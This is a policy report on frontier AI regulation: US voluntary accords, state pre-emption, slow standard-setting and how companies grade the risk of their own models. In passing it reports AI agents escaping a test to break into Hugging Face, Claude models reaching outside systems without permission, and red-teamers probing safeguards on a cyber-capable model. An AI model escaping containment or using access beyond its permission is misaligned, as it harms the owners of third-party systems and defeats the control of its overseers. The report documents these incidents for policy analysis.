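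Supporters see the accord as a quick way to get competitors to accept common duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump argued to reporters that the models are so complex that it is very hard for an outsider "to come out and get into" them, and he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start. It goes further than California's SB 53 in one respect, because it calls for a company to have an outside assessor, while SB 53 requires a company only to describe how it uses outside assessors.

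*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the document "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but warns that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the whole approach. Duball quotes him as saying that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the harm, because the public suffers the consequences of the developers' unsafe decisions.

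The events of the previous months support Pascal's view. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies already followed several of the practices. OpenAI's mechanism for keeping its model off the open web failed in the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached outside systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from the safety staff might have helped. An outside auditor might have too, if the company had given it enough access and listened to it.

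Even if every signatory kept its word, the accord would not be a standard. None of its four layers specifies how dangerous a model may be or when a company must hold one back. The auditor checks whether the company's controls achieve the purposes the company has chosen. The companies could set the missing rules at the regular meetings, but they would then be writing their own standard.

Government enforcement would also start late. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misuse the models, but the harm may have happened by then. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, which can act against a company whose public promises mislead its customers.

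That leaves much of the enforcement of AI safety to private lawsuits. Duball describes a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, in which the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI violated California's computer fraud law and argue that the agent's autonomy is no defence. Anthropic warned prospective investors that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots. A published standard would help both sides in such a case, since a court could ask whether the company had met it.

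Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House still treats frontier AI mainly as a national security matter.

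### Congress and the states

Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier models. Duball described it as at an impasse at the end of September, when Trump still opposed federal legislation. An earlier House task force on AI had laid out principles and possible laws in a report, but Speaker Mike Johnson later said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the task force's proposals and that consensus was "elusive".

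Much of the argument in Congress concerns pre-emption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. The industry and the White House want one set of rules for the whole country. In its fact sheet, the White House complains of an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" created by the states. Opponents reply that the only binding American rules are state laws. If Congress overrode the laws of California, New York and Illinois without replacing them, the United States would have no binding safety rule for frontier models.

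An earlier attempt to override state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the White House still needs Congress to override them. Its legislative proposal would do that without creating a new regulator, according to a summary in the policy database AGORA, which lists the proposal as *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*.

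In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a compromise draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The time limit would let the states act again if the federal rules proved too weak. A safety group complained that the plan did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI".

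After the November midterm elections, Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027 (Smith, 2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to persist but sees a chance of a federal standard. Londono writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that members of the new Congress want to regulate AI, but that their bills will have to survive a presidential veto. He welcomes this as an opening for light-touch rules.

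Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, a federal standard needs either his signature or many Republican votes, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. One possible bargain would give the White House pre-emption of state laws in return for binding safety duties. Its value would depend on whether those duties were at least as strict as the state laws they replaced. Congressional committees can summon witnesses and demand documents without the president's signature, and the new majority could use that power to ask for the unpublished framework.

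## Why do most countries have no safety standard of their own?

The fight over pre-emption helps explain why the United States has no federal standard, but it does not explain why Britain, Singapore or Ghana has none. People usually blame the absence there on slow procedures, immature science, a shortage of experts, a lack of power over foreign companies, or industry pressure. Some governments also think a standard would be a mistake, at least for now.

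Each of these explanations is true in some countries. To judge how much each one matters, it helps to check whether countries without the problem have set a standard, and whether countries with it have set one anyway.

### Standards take years, models take weeks

The European Union is the clearest example of slow progress because its AI Act relies on technical standards that mostly don't exist yet. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards bodies, to produce standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and then missed the Commission's extension to August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, came out in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. The rest were still in development.

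The EU gave the missing technical standards as one reason for postponing its rules for high-risk AI. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models, which include frontier AI, and was pointing developers to the Code of Practice instead.

Delays like this are normal. In *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*, CEN and CENELEC cite a Commission figure that the average harmonised standard in 2024 took 6.1 years from request to citation in the Official Journal. The Commission takes 1.7 years to prepare and adopt the request. Drafting takes 3.1 years, or 4.4 if the text builds on an international standard, and publication and citation take another 1.2. The two bodies attribute about half of the total to Commission procedures, which is fair for standards drafted from scratch in Europe. For standards based on international work, drafting takes about 60 per cent of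 the total by their own figures.

Models change much faster than standards. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index, which combines scores from many tests, for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since another model overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Sina's *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, gives an average of 44 days between new American and Chinese models since April 2026, a third of the earlier interval. At that pace, about 50 new models would appear in the time Europe takes to produce an average standard. If the Commission had started on a request for a frontier-model standard in December 2026, the standard would take legal effect in early 2033.

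In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average to four years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would set clearer deadlines, let companies use interim drafts to help show that they comply, and clarify when the Commission can fall back on "common specifications" if no standard is ready. Parliament and the member states still have to agree. But four years is still long enough for more than 30 models to be released. Even ordinary European standards, which skip the Commission's request and reviews, take 2.6 years to draft.

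The Commission is also under pressure to open up the process, which tends to slow it down. Its own proposal would strengthen the duty to involve small companies, academics and civil society. In November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness in how the standards bodies develop AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

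Still, comparing six years with seven weeks overstates the problem. A new leader on the index may be only slightly better than the last one, and a standard doesn't have to change every time a model does. The American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours has outlasted many generations of aircraft. Specific tests and compute thresholds do go out of date, but a regulator can put them in an annex and revise them separately.

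Slow standards procedures explain why Europe has a code instead of a standard, but not why other countries have neither. Governments can move quickly when they don't need a standards committee to reach consensus. Experts and officials wrote the EU's Code of Practice in less than a year, and California's governor signed a frontier AI bill twelve months after vetoing another.

### Experts have not agreed on the tests

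Standards committees mostly write down what experts already agree on, and experts agree on little about frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and assume a system designed for a narrow task.

Ordinary safety engineering starts from a product's intended use. Engineers work out who will operate the product, where, and how people might misuse it, then set a goal such as "no single failure shall cause loss of life" and check the design against it. A frontier model has no single intended use, and its abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it, so nobody can list all the situations in which it has to be safe.

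Test results also depend on who designs the tests. Qiao and colleagues point out that the same model can get different verdicts under different risk categories, benchmarks and simulated attacks. If a government wrote a pass mark into law today, a developer whose model failed could find another respectable test that the model passed.

But part of the problem is practical, not scientific. *Open Problems* separates questions on which experts disagree from cases where they agree but organisations don't follow through. A government could deal with the second kind now. For example, most organisations don't systematically list how people could misuse their models, and a law could require them to try. A law can also demand "sufficient" containment and leave the details to a manual that experts revise, as American laboratory rules do.

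Agreement on testing is growing too. In February 2026, an international network of government testing bodies published areas of consensus on how to run automated evaluations.

The science is also the same everywhere, and the EU, California and South Korea passed their laws with no better tests than anyone else had. The gaps in the science therefore don't explain which countries have a law as well as they explain what the laws contain, especially why they let developers choose their own thresholds.

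### Some governments lack the people to check a model

Qiao and colleagues rated their 24 countries on 22 indicators, using five tiers for each indicator. A country in the top two tiers had "relatively stable arrangements". The table shows some of the results.

| What the country can do | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Write and update standards | About two-thirds |
| Watch for signs of new risks | About two-thirds |
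| Research AI safety and model risks | Nearly half |
| Respond to incidents and learn from them | Around 40% |
| Attack-test and audit AI systems | Under 40% |
| Control what AI agents may do and trace who is responsible | Around one-third |
| Collect reports of incidents and near misses | Around one-quarter |
| Define who is responsible for what | Around one-quarter |
| Reduce risks and control how models are deployed | About one-fifth |

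Countries are much better at writing rules than at checking and enforcing them. Of the 24 countries rated, the 13 high-income ones were clearly better prepared overall than the other 11. Because high-income countries make up more than half of the sample, average preparedness worldwide is probably lower. The ratings are based on public documents, so they can leave out what a government does in secret and be too high for arrangements that work badly.

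Prabhakar and colleagues used another method for seven countries and the EU. They collected each government's laws, strategies and guidance, scored them against a written scale, and tied every score to a specific provision. The scores are therefore easy to check, but they measure only what is written in a policy, not whether anyone enforces it. The researchers deliberately gave no credit for having more computing power or a larger AI workforce. They note, however, that a government with large public computers can support independent testing directly, while one that depends on imported chips and foreign cloud services faces different constraints. Governments also need lawyers and auditors as well as engineers.

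Lack of capacity explains less than it first appears to. If two-thirds of the countries assessed can write and update standards, most are not held back by a shortage of drafters. Singapore has committed S$1 billion to AI over five years and wants 15,000 AI practitioners by 2028, yet it relies on non-binding tools. Britain's AI Security Institute has drawn on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems for a single report, but it has no power to block any of them. The EU, by contrast, started enforcing binding rules with an evaluation unit of 36 people.

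The shortage of specialists is real, however, in a poor country that has only a handful. It could quickly copy another country's law, but it would have too few specialists to check developers' test results and would have to accept them.

### Most countries host no frontier developer

A rule has little force if the regulator can't act against a company that breaks it. Epoch AI found that American developers had made every model at the frontier of its index since 2023. Prabhakar and colleagues cite independent assessments that put the leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind in mid-2026. A government outside the United States and China usually cannot inspect the site where a developer trains a model, question the staff or stop the training run.

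A country can close its market to a developer, but for a small country this is a weak threat, because its businesses would lose the product while the developer lost a tiny share of its sales. Large markets can face this problem too. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, from the EU because it found European regulation too unpredictable.

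Closing the market also gives little protection against the worst harms. Someone abroad could still use the model to attack the country's hospitals or to develop a pathogen that crosses its border.

South Korea legislated anyway, although according to Epoch AI's figures, the only models above the law's compute threshold in May 2026 were American. EU countries solved the problem by legislating together. Malta or Latvia could not influence OpenAI alone, but EU law lets the European Commission fine the company.

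Countries outside the EU may benefit from its rules. If a developer improves its safety testing to comply with them, customers in Ghana are likely to get the same safer model, which leaves Ghana with less reason to legislate. Countries could also adopt another country's standard, much as many medicines regulators rely on approvals by larger agencies, but nobody has yet written a frontier AI standard that specifies an acceptable level of risk. An international body might eventually write one. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include promoting safe AI.

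### Lobbying and the fear of falling behind

Governments that have power over developers often worry about driving them away. The best-documented case is California's SB 1047, the bill that came closest to giving the state a real safety standard.

California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. No American frontier AI law now in force contains any such limit, though the word "unreasonable"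 is vague.

The legislature passed the bill in August 2024 over the objections of OpenAI, Google and Meta. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and push engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Critics outside these companies included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who feared that the bill would hurt universities and developers who publish their models' weights. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill and considered it a modest minimum. Supporters pointed out that it mostly required tests that the companies had already promised to carry out. Anthropic, which had won several amendments, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

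Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it used size as a measure of danger, and a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it would impose strict rules on a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that the veto left powerful companies with no binding restrictions while Congress did nothing.

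A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ cutoff and also does not account for the setting in which people use a model. That suggests his stated objections were not his only reasons for the veto. SB 53 leaves out the binding limits that worried the companies most, which were the duty of reasonable care, the compulsory audit, the shutdown requirement and the limit on release. A more charitable explanation is that a crude cutoff does less damage in a law with light duties, and that by then Newsom had a report from experts he had asked for advice. Both explanations are plausible.

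Europe's recent simplification is weaker evidence for the influence of industry. The EU adopted the AI Omnibus (on 29 May 2026, according to the European Parliament) amid talk of reducing burdens and protecting Europe's competitiveness. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act over-regulates, but that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only buy time. The European Parliament's researchers give more practical reasons for the changes: standards were missing and national authorities were not yet in place. Both competitiveness concerns and these practical problems could have played a part. But the duties on frontier developers took effect on schedule, so any delay caused by industry pressure was to the rules for high-risk uses.

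In Washington, worries about competition are mainly about China. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its powerful Kimi K3 model, NDTV reported that David Sacks argued the United States should not slow AI down with excessive regulation. That argument can sway a government that thinks it is in a race. It matters much less in a country with no frontier developer, although such a country may still hesitate to annoy companies that could build data centres there.

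### The case for waiting

Some governments have no standard because they don't want one yet. In its February 2024 response to a consultation on AI regulation, the British government said it expected every country to need legislation eventually, once people understood the risks better. But it warned that binding rules introduced too soon could miss the real risks, go out of date quickly and stifle innovation.

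The case for waiting rests partly on what a government learns in the meantime. Suppose a law passed today would prevent $1 billion of harm a year, and a better-informed law passed in two years would prevent $3 billion a year. Waiting costs $2 billion, which the better law makes up in its first year by preventing $2 billion more harm than the early law would have. This assumes that the government can't improve the early law as it learns more. Supporters of waiting think early laws are often hard to improve, because legislatures have little time to reopen them and companies that have paid to comply may want to keep them.

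Compute thresholds are a good example for governments that worry a safety standard will soon be outdated. In 2023, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations looked like a reasonable way to single out the most dangerous future models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in August 2025, was trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The estimate is speculative, but if it is right, GPT-5 fell below California's cutoff of 10²⁶.

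Early rules can also entrench the largest companies. A safety team and an annual audit cost roughly the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so they burden smaller rivals more. If regulation delays a useful medical or scientific tool, people lose its benefits, even though nobody can identify whom it would have helped.

Many governments would also rather regulate uses than models. The same model can write a birthday poem, screen job applicants or advise a surgeon, and only some of these uses are dangerous. A medical regulator already knows what evidence a diagnostic tool needs and can ask for it whichever model the tool contains. Its rules still apply when a new model is released. Britain and Japan lean towards this approach.

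Waiting is a reasonable policy for harms that arrive gradually and can be put right. It works badly for catastrophes, because a better law can't make up for a pandemic that started during a two-year wait. Businesses may also come to depend on a technology before anyone understands its dangers, and by then strict rules are much more expensive. The sociologist David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980.

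Regulating uses also leaves gaps where frontier models are most worrying. No sector regulator is responsible for a criminal who asks a model for help with a pathogen. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test, before it was part of any product that a medical or financial regulator would supervise.

Legislators can reduce the risk of getting stuck with bad rules by requiring regular reviews, as California did for its definitions, or by giving the law an expiry date. Some of the evidence that governments were waiting for has also arrived, as the Carnegie Endowment's review of SB 53 showed. The best remaining argument for delay is that nobody knows where to set the limits, but that is a better reason to pass a law with adjustable limits than to pass no law.

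### Which explanation fits which country

The United States has the developers, the experts and legal power over both, so its problem is political. Even perfect tests would not settle the dispute over state laws or persuade a president who prefers voluntary commitments. Federal officials are willing to work on standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026, but no law makes any such standards compulsory.

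Britain also has the expertise, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though its parent company is American. Choice best explains why Britain has no standard. The Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models and has not done so, which suggests it is also reluctant to deter investors. Japan and Singapore have made a similar choice with less hesitation, and neither has a domestic developer at the frontier that would force the government to decide whether to set a standard.

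The EU, by contrast, has a binding law and the market power to back it, but no technical standard for frontier models. This gap is largely due to slow procedures, unsettled science and the Commission's decision to rely on the Code of Practice. That decision matters because CEN and CENELEC cannot start drafting a harmonised standard until the Commission asks for one.

For a small or poor country without a developer, the main obstacles are a lack of leverage over foreign developers and, often, a lack of staff. Faster domestic procedures would change little, and the country has no local frontier industry to lobby against a law. It can join its neighbours in a shared law, as the Europeans did, or adopt a standard written by someone else who can also check compliance.

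## How do AI companies classify the risk of their own models?

Most laws leave the first judgement of a frontier model's risk to its developer, so the risk classes now in use come from companies' own safety frameworks. A typical framework consists of if-then rules. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, chooses matching safeguards, and then tests each new model. If a model has the capability, or the tests can't rule it out, the developer must put the safeguards in place before going further.

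People who disagree about the danger can still agree on rules like these. For example, someone who doubts that models will ever help terrorists can accept an expensive safeguard that applies only if models do.

The nonprofit evaluator METR, then called ARC Evals, promoted the idea in September 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that month. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later in May, at the AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to set its own thresholds for when a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. By December 2025, 20 companies had signed and METR counted 12 with a published framework. Some laws,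 including California's, now require one.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it based on the biosafety levels of microbiology laboratories. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the current one on Anthropic's policy page (2026) on 2 December. In this version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the ASLs describe only safeguards already in use. The company found it "overly rigid" to list the controls that future models would need, and now uses four thresholds:

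- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. These include classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers), checks on users who get exemptions, rewards for people who find ways round the safeguards, and security against theft of the weights.
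- **Novel chemical and biological weapons.** The model can stand in for scarce experts. With its help, a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon would have to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use.
- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on the model, and it has enough access and ability to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic plans to report on its models' behaviour and on how it monitors them.
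- **Automated research.** AI can replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up their work.

Either of two developments would cross the research threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The other is AI progress at twice the normal rate, if automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, the effective scale of training grows 9-fold in a year. At twice the normal rate, they would make two years' progress in one, and the scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

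This threshold has been hard to apply. In a February entry in its list of policy updates (2026), Anthropic admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that an earlier version of the threshold had been met, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told the US securities regulator it had met the current version, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both judgements can be right, because the doubling describes the pace of a company's research, not the ability of one model.

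Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision on a model. They base it on a risk report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August bases its case about misalignment on eight claims, among them that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and includes a review by Claude itself. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, are normally just told of the decision. But the decision needs their approval if it relies heavily on marginal risk, for example on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

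### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model is High in one of these areas if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model is Critical if it creates a new route to severe harm that has no ready precedent.

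OpenAI classes a model as High in biology if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a regulated or new biological agent from start to finish "without human intervention". Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must secure its weights and put safeguards against misuse in place. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

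OpenAI also sets a higher threshold than Anthropic for the pace of research. It rates self-improvement as Critical if a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. If automation tripled a company's normal pace of research, the company would cross Anthropic's threshold but could still be below OpenAI's Critical level, unless it also had a superhuman research agent. Critical self-improvement requires OpenAI to halt until it has specified adequate safeguards, while crossing Anthropic's threshold leads to closer monitoring, security research and more outside review, but no automatic halt.

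OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can act without the group. Only the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

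*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the company had not yet specified any safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI had to specify them in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in an unreleased model called Astra.

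OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). In tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI decided its safeguards had to address both criminal use of the model and unauthorised attacks by the model itself. It trained Astra to refuse more often, added monitoring that can stop a task, and limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. When testers tried to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was low enough and released the model two days later, as it announced in *Safety overview* (2026).

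So OpenAI was defining adequate safeguards for a Critical model while preparing to release one. In 2025, it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it was still promising to do so. In late September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for good answers. By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* listed separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

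### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, has a single level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this level if the help it gives people with low to medium resources would cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" in the company's reference scenarios. The company also sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels to give itself time to prepare.

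At the weapons level, the company recommends protecting the model's weights at roughly the second of five security levels devised by the research institute RAND. Before a public release, it also prepares a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the release is safe enough. Internal governance bodies decide whether the argument is adequate, and the framework gives no outsider the power to overrule them.

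Google DeepMind's list also includes harmful manipulation, a model's ability to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025 because it thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and because persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that society would have to respond but didn't think this excused OpenAI. A very manipulative model could therefore reach a critical level under Google DeepMind's framework and have no risk class under OpenAI's.

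xAI took a different approach in its August 2025 *Risk Management Framework*. For weapons-related misuse, its main release test was how often the model answered forbidden questions with its safeguards on. The rate had to be below 1 in 20. This is easier to check than "significant help" or "severe scale", but it measures the safeguards and not what the model could do without them. It is also a weak limit if users can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 5 per cent chance of success, someone who made 14 attempts would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer.

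### One model under four frameworks

A hypothetical model can guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen far better than any tool from 2021 could, but would be little help to a leading specialist. With its safeguards on, it answers 3 per cent of forbidden questions. Its developer then connects it to a robotic laboratory, where it can make the same pathogen without human help. The table shows how each framework would probably treat this model.

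| Framework | The model coaches a graduate | The model also runs the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Crosses the known-weapons threshold; ASL-3 protections | No higher biological threshold, because the pathogen is not new |
| OpenAI | High; security and misuse safeguards before release | Critical; development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Reaches the weapons level if the expected harm is severe enough; safety case before release | Same level |
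| xAI | Passes the 1-in-20 test | Passes if the rate stays below 1 in 20 |

All four developers could release the coaching model, though under different conditions. They would disagree more about the laboratory version. A model that can make a known pathogen without human help qualifies for OpenAI's highest rating, while Anthropic reserves its stricter biological threshold for new weapons. Anthropic could still decide that the laboratory version needed more protection, but its thresholds wouldn't require it.

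The answer under Google DeepMind's framework also depends on what "expected harm" means. If the model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, the additional expected harm would be two deaths a year. An attack that kills 10,000 people would be severe, but an average of two deaths a year might not seem so, and the wording doesn't make clear which number to use.

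The result can also depend on rivals. Suppose another company has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards. OpenAI may lower its requirements, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it admits the change publicly, and if its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. Anthropic may use the rival's release as a reason to go ahead, but it needs approval from its board and trust if this argument plays a major role in the decision.

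### What became of the promises to stop

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause developing and deploying a model if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the model reached the next level, as the research group GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2024, Anthropic described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

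Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up the unconditional promise because it expected the problem.

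Anthropic still promises to delay development in some cases if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its automated-research threshold. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models control the risks well and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies. Both conditions may rarely hold, because several companies are close to the frontier and keep their best work secret. The promise covers only models that cross the research threshold, so a model that could help design a new pandemic would not by itself require a delay.

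Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the new policy, told TIME that he understood the reasons for the change. But he worried that without clear thresholds, the danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed, because they made no exception for what competitors were doing.

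In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes safety goals and reports on its progress, but does not treat the goals as hard commitments. One goal was to become at least as good at finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic achieved this on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. Since April, the policy has also stated that the company may pause even when no rule requires it. Anthropic announced such a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

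OpenAI kept more of its promise. Its first framework, in December 2023, allowed further development of a model only if it rated "high" or below with safeguards in place. The 2025 version still requires a halt at Critical, but allows work to resume once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. This rule delayed Astra, but it relied on OpenAI's own judgement of when the model was Critical and which safeguards were enough.

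### How outsiders grade the frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, updated in December 2025, quotes the 12 published frameworks side by side on topics such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights, and the conditions for halting release or development. The frameworks have a similar structure and tend to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. But METR doesn't grade them, and frameworks that share an element can still differ greatly on it, as the laboratory example shows.

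The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, publishes grades for AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*. Its staff collect public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and independent experts assign the grades. The December 2025 edition used 35 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including xAI and Meta, got a D or D−. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI more capable than people. The grades cover much more than safety frameworks. They also reward openness, so a company can lose marks for safety work it keeps secret. They predate Anthropic's February 2026 policy and OpenAI's first Critical rating.

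In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR private data and an unredacted risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought these models might already have crossed the automated-research threshold. Anthropic had reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report, though most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

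The public can't check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. Its policy requires a full outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic itself has placed above the research threshold. Anthropic chooses the reviewer, with the trust's approval.

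## What should be measured to place a model in a risk class?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can put the same model in different risk classes partly because they measure different things. An official scale would need measurements that an inspector could repeat with the same result. Ideally, the measurements would also predict harm, be available early enough to act on, be hard to manipulate and be open to outside checks.

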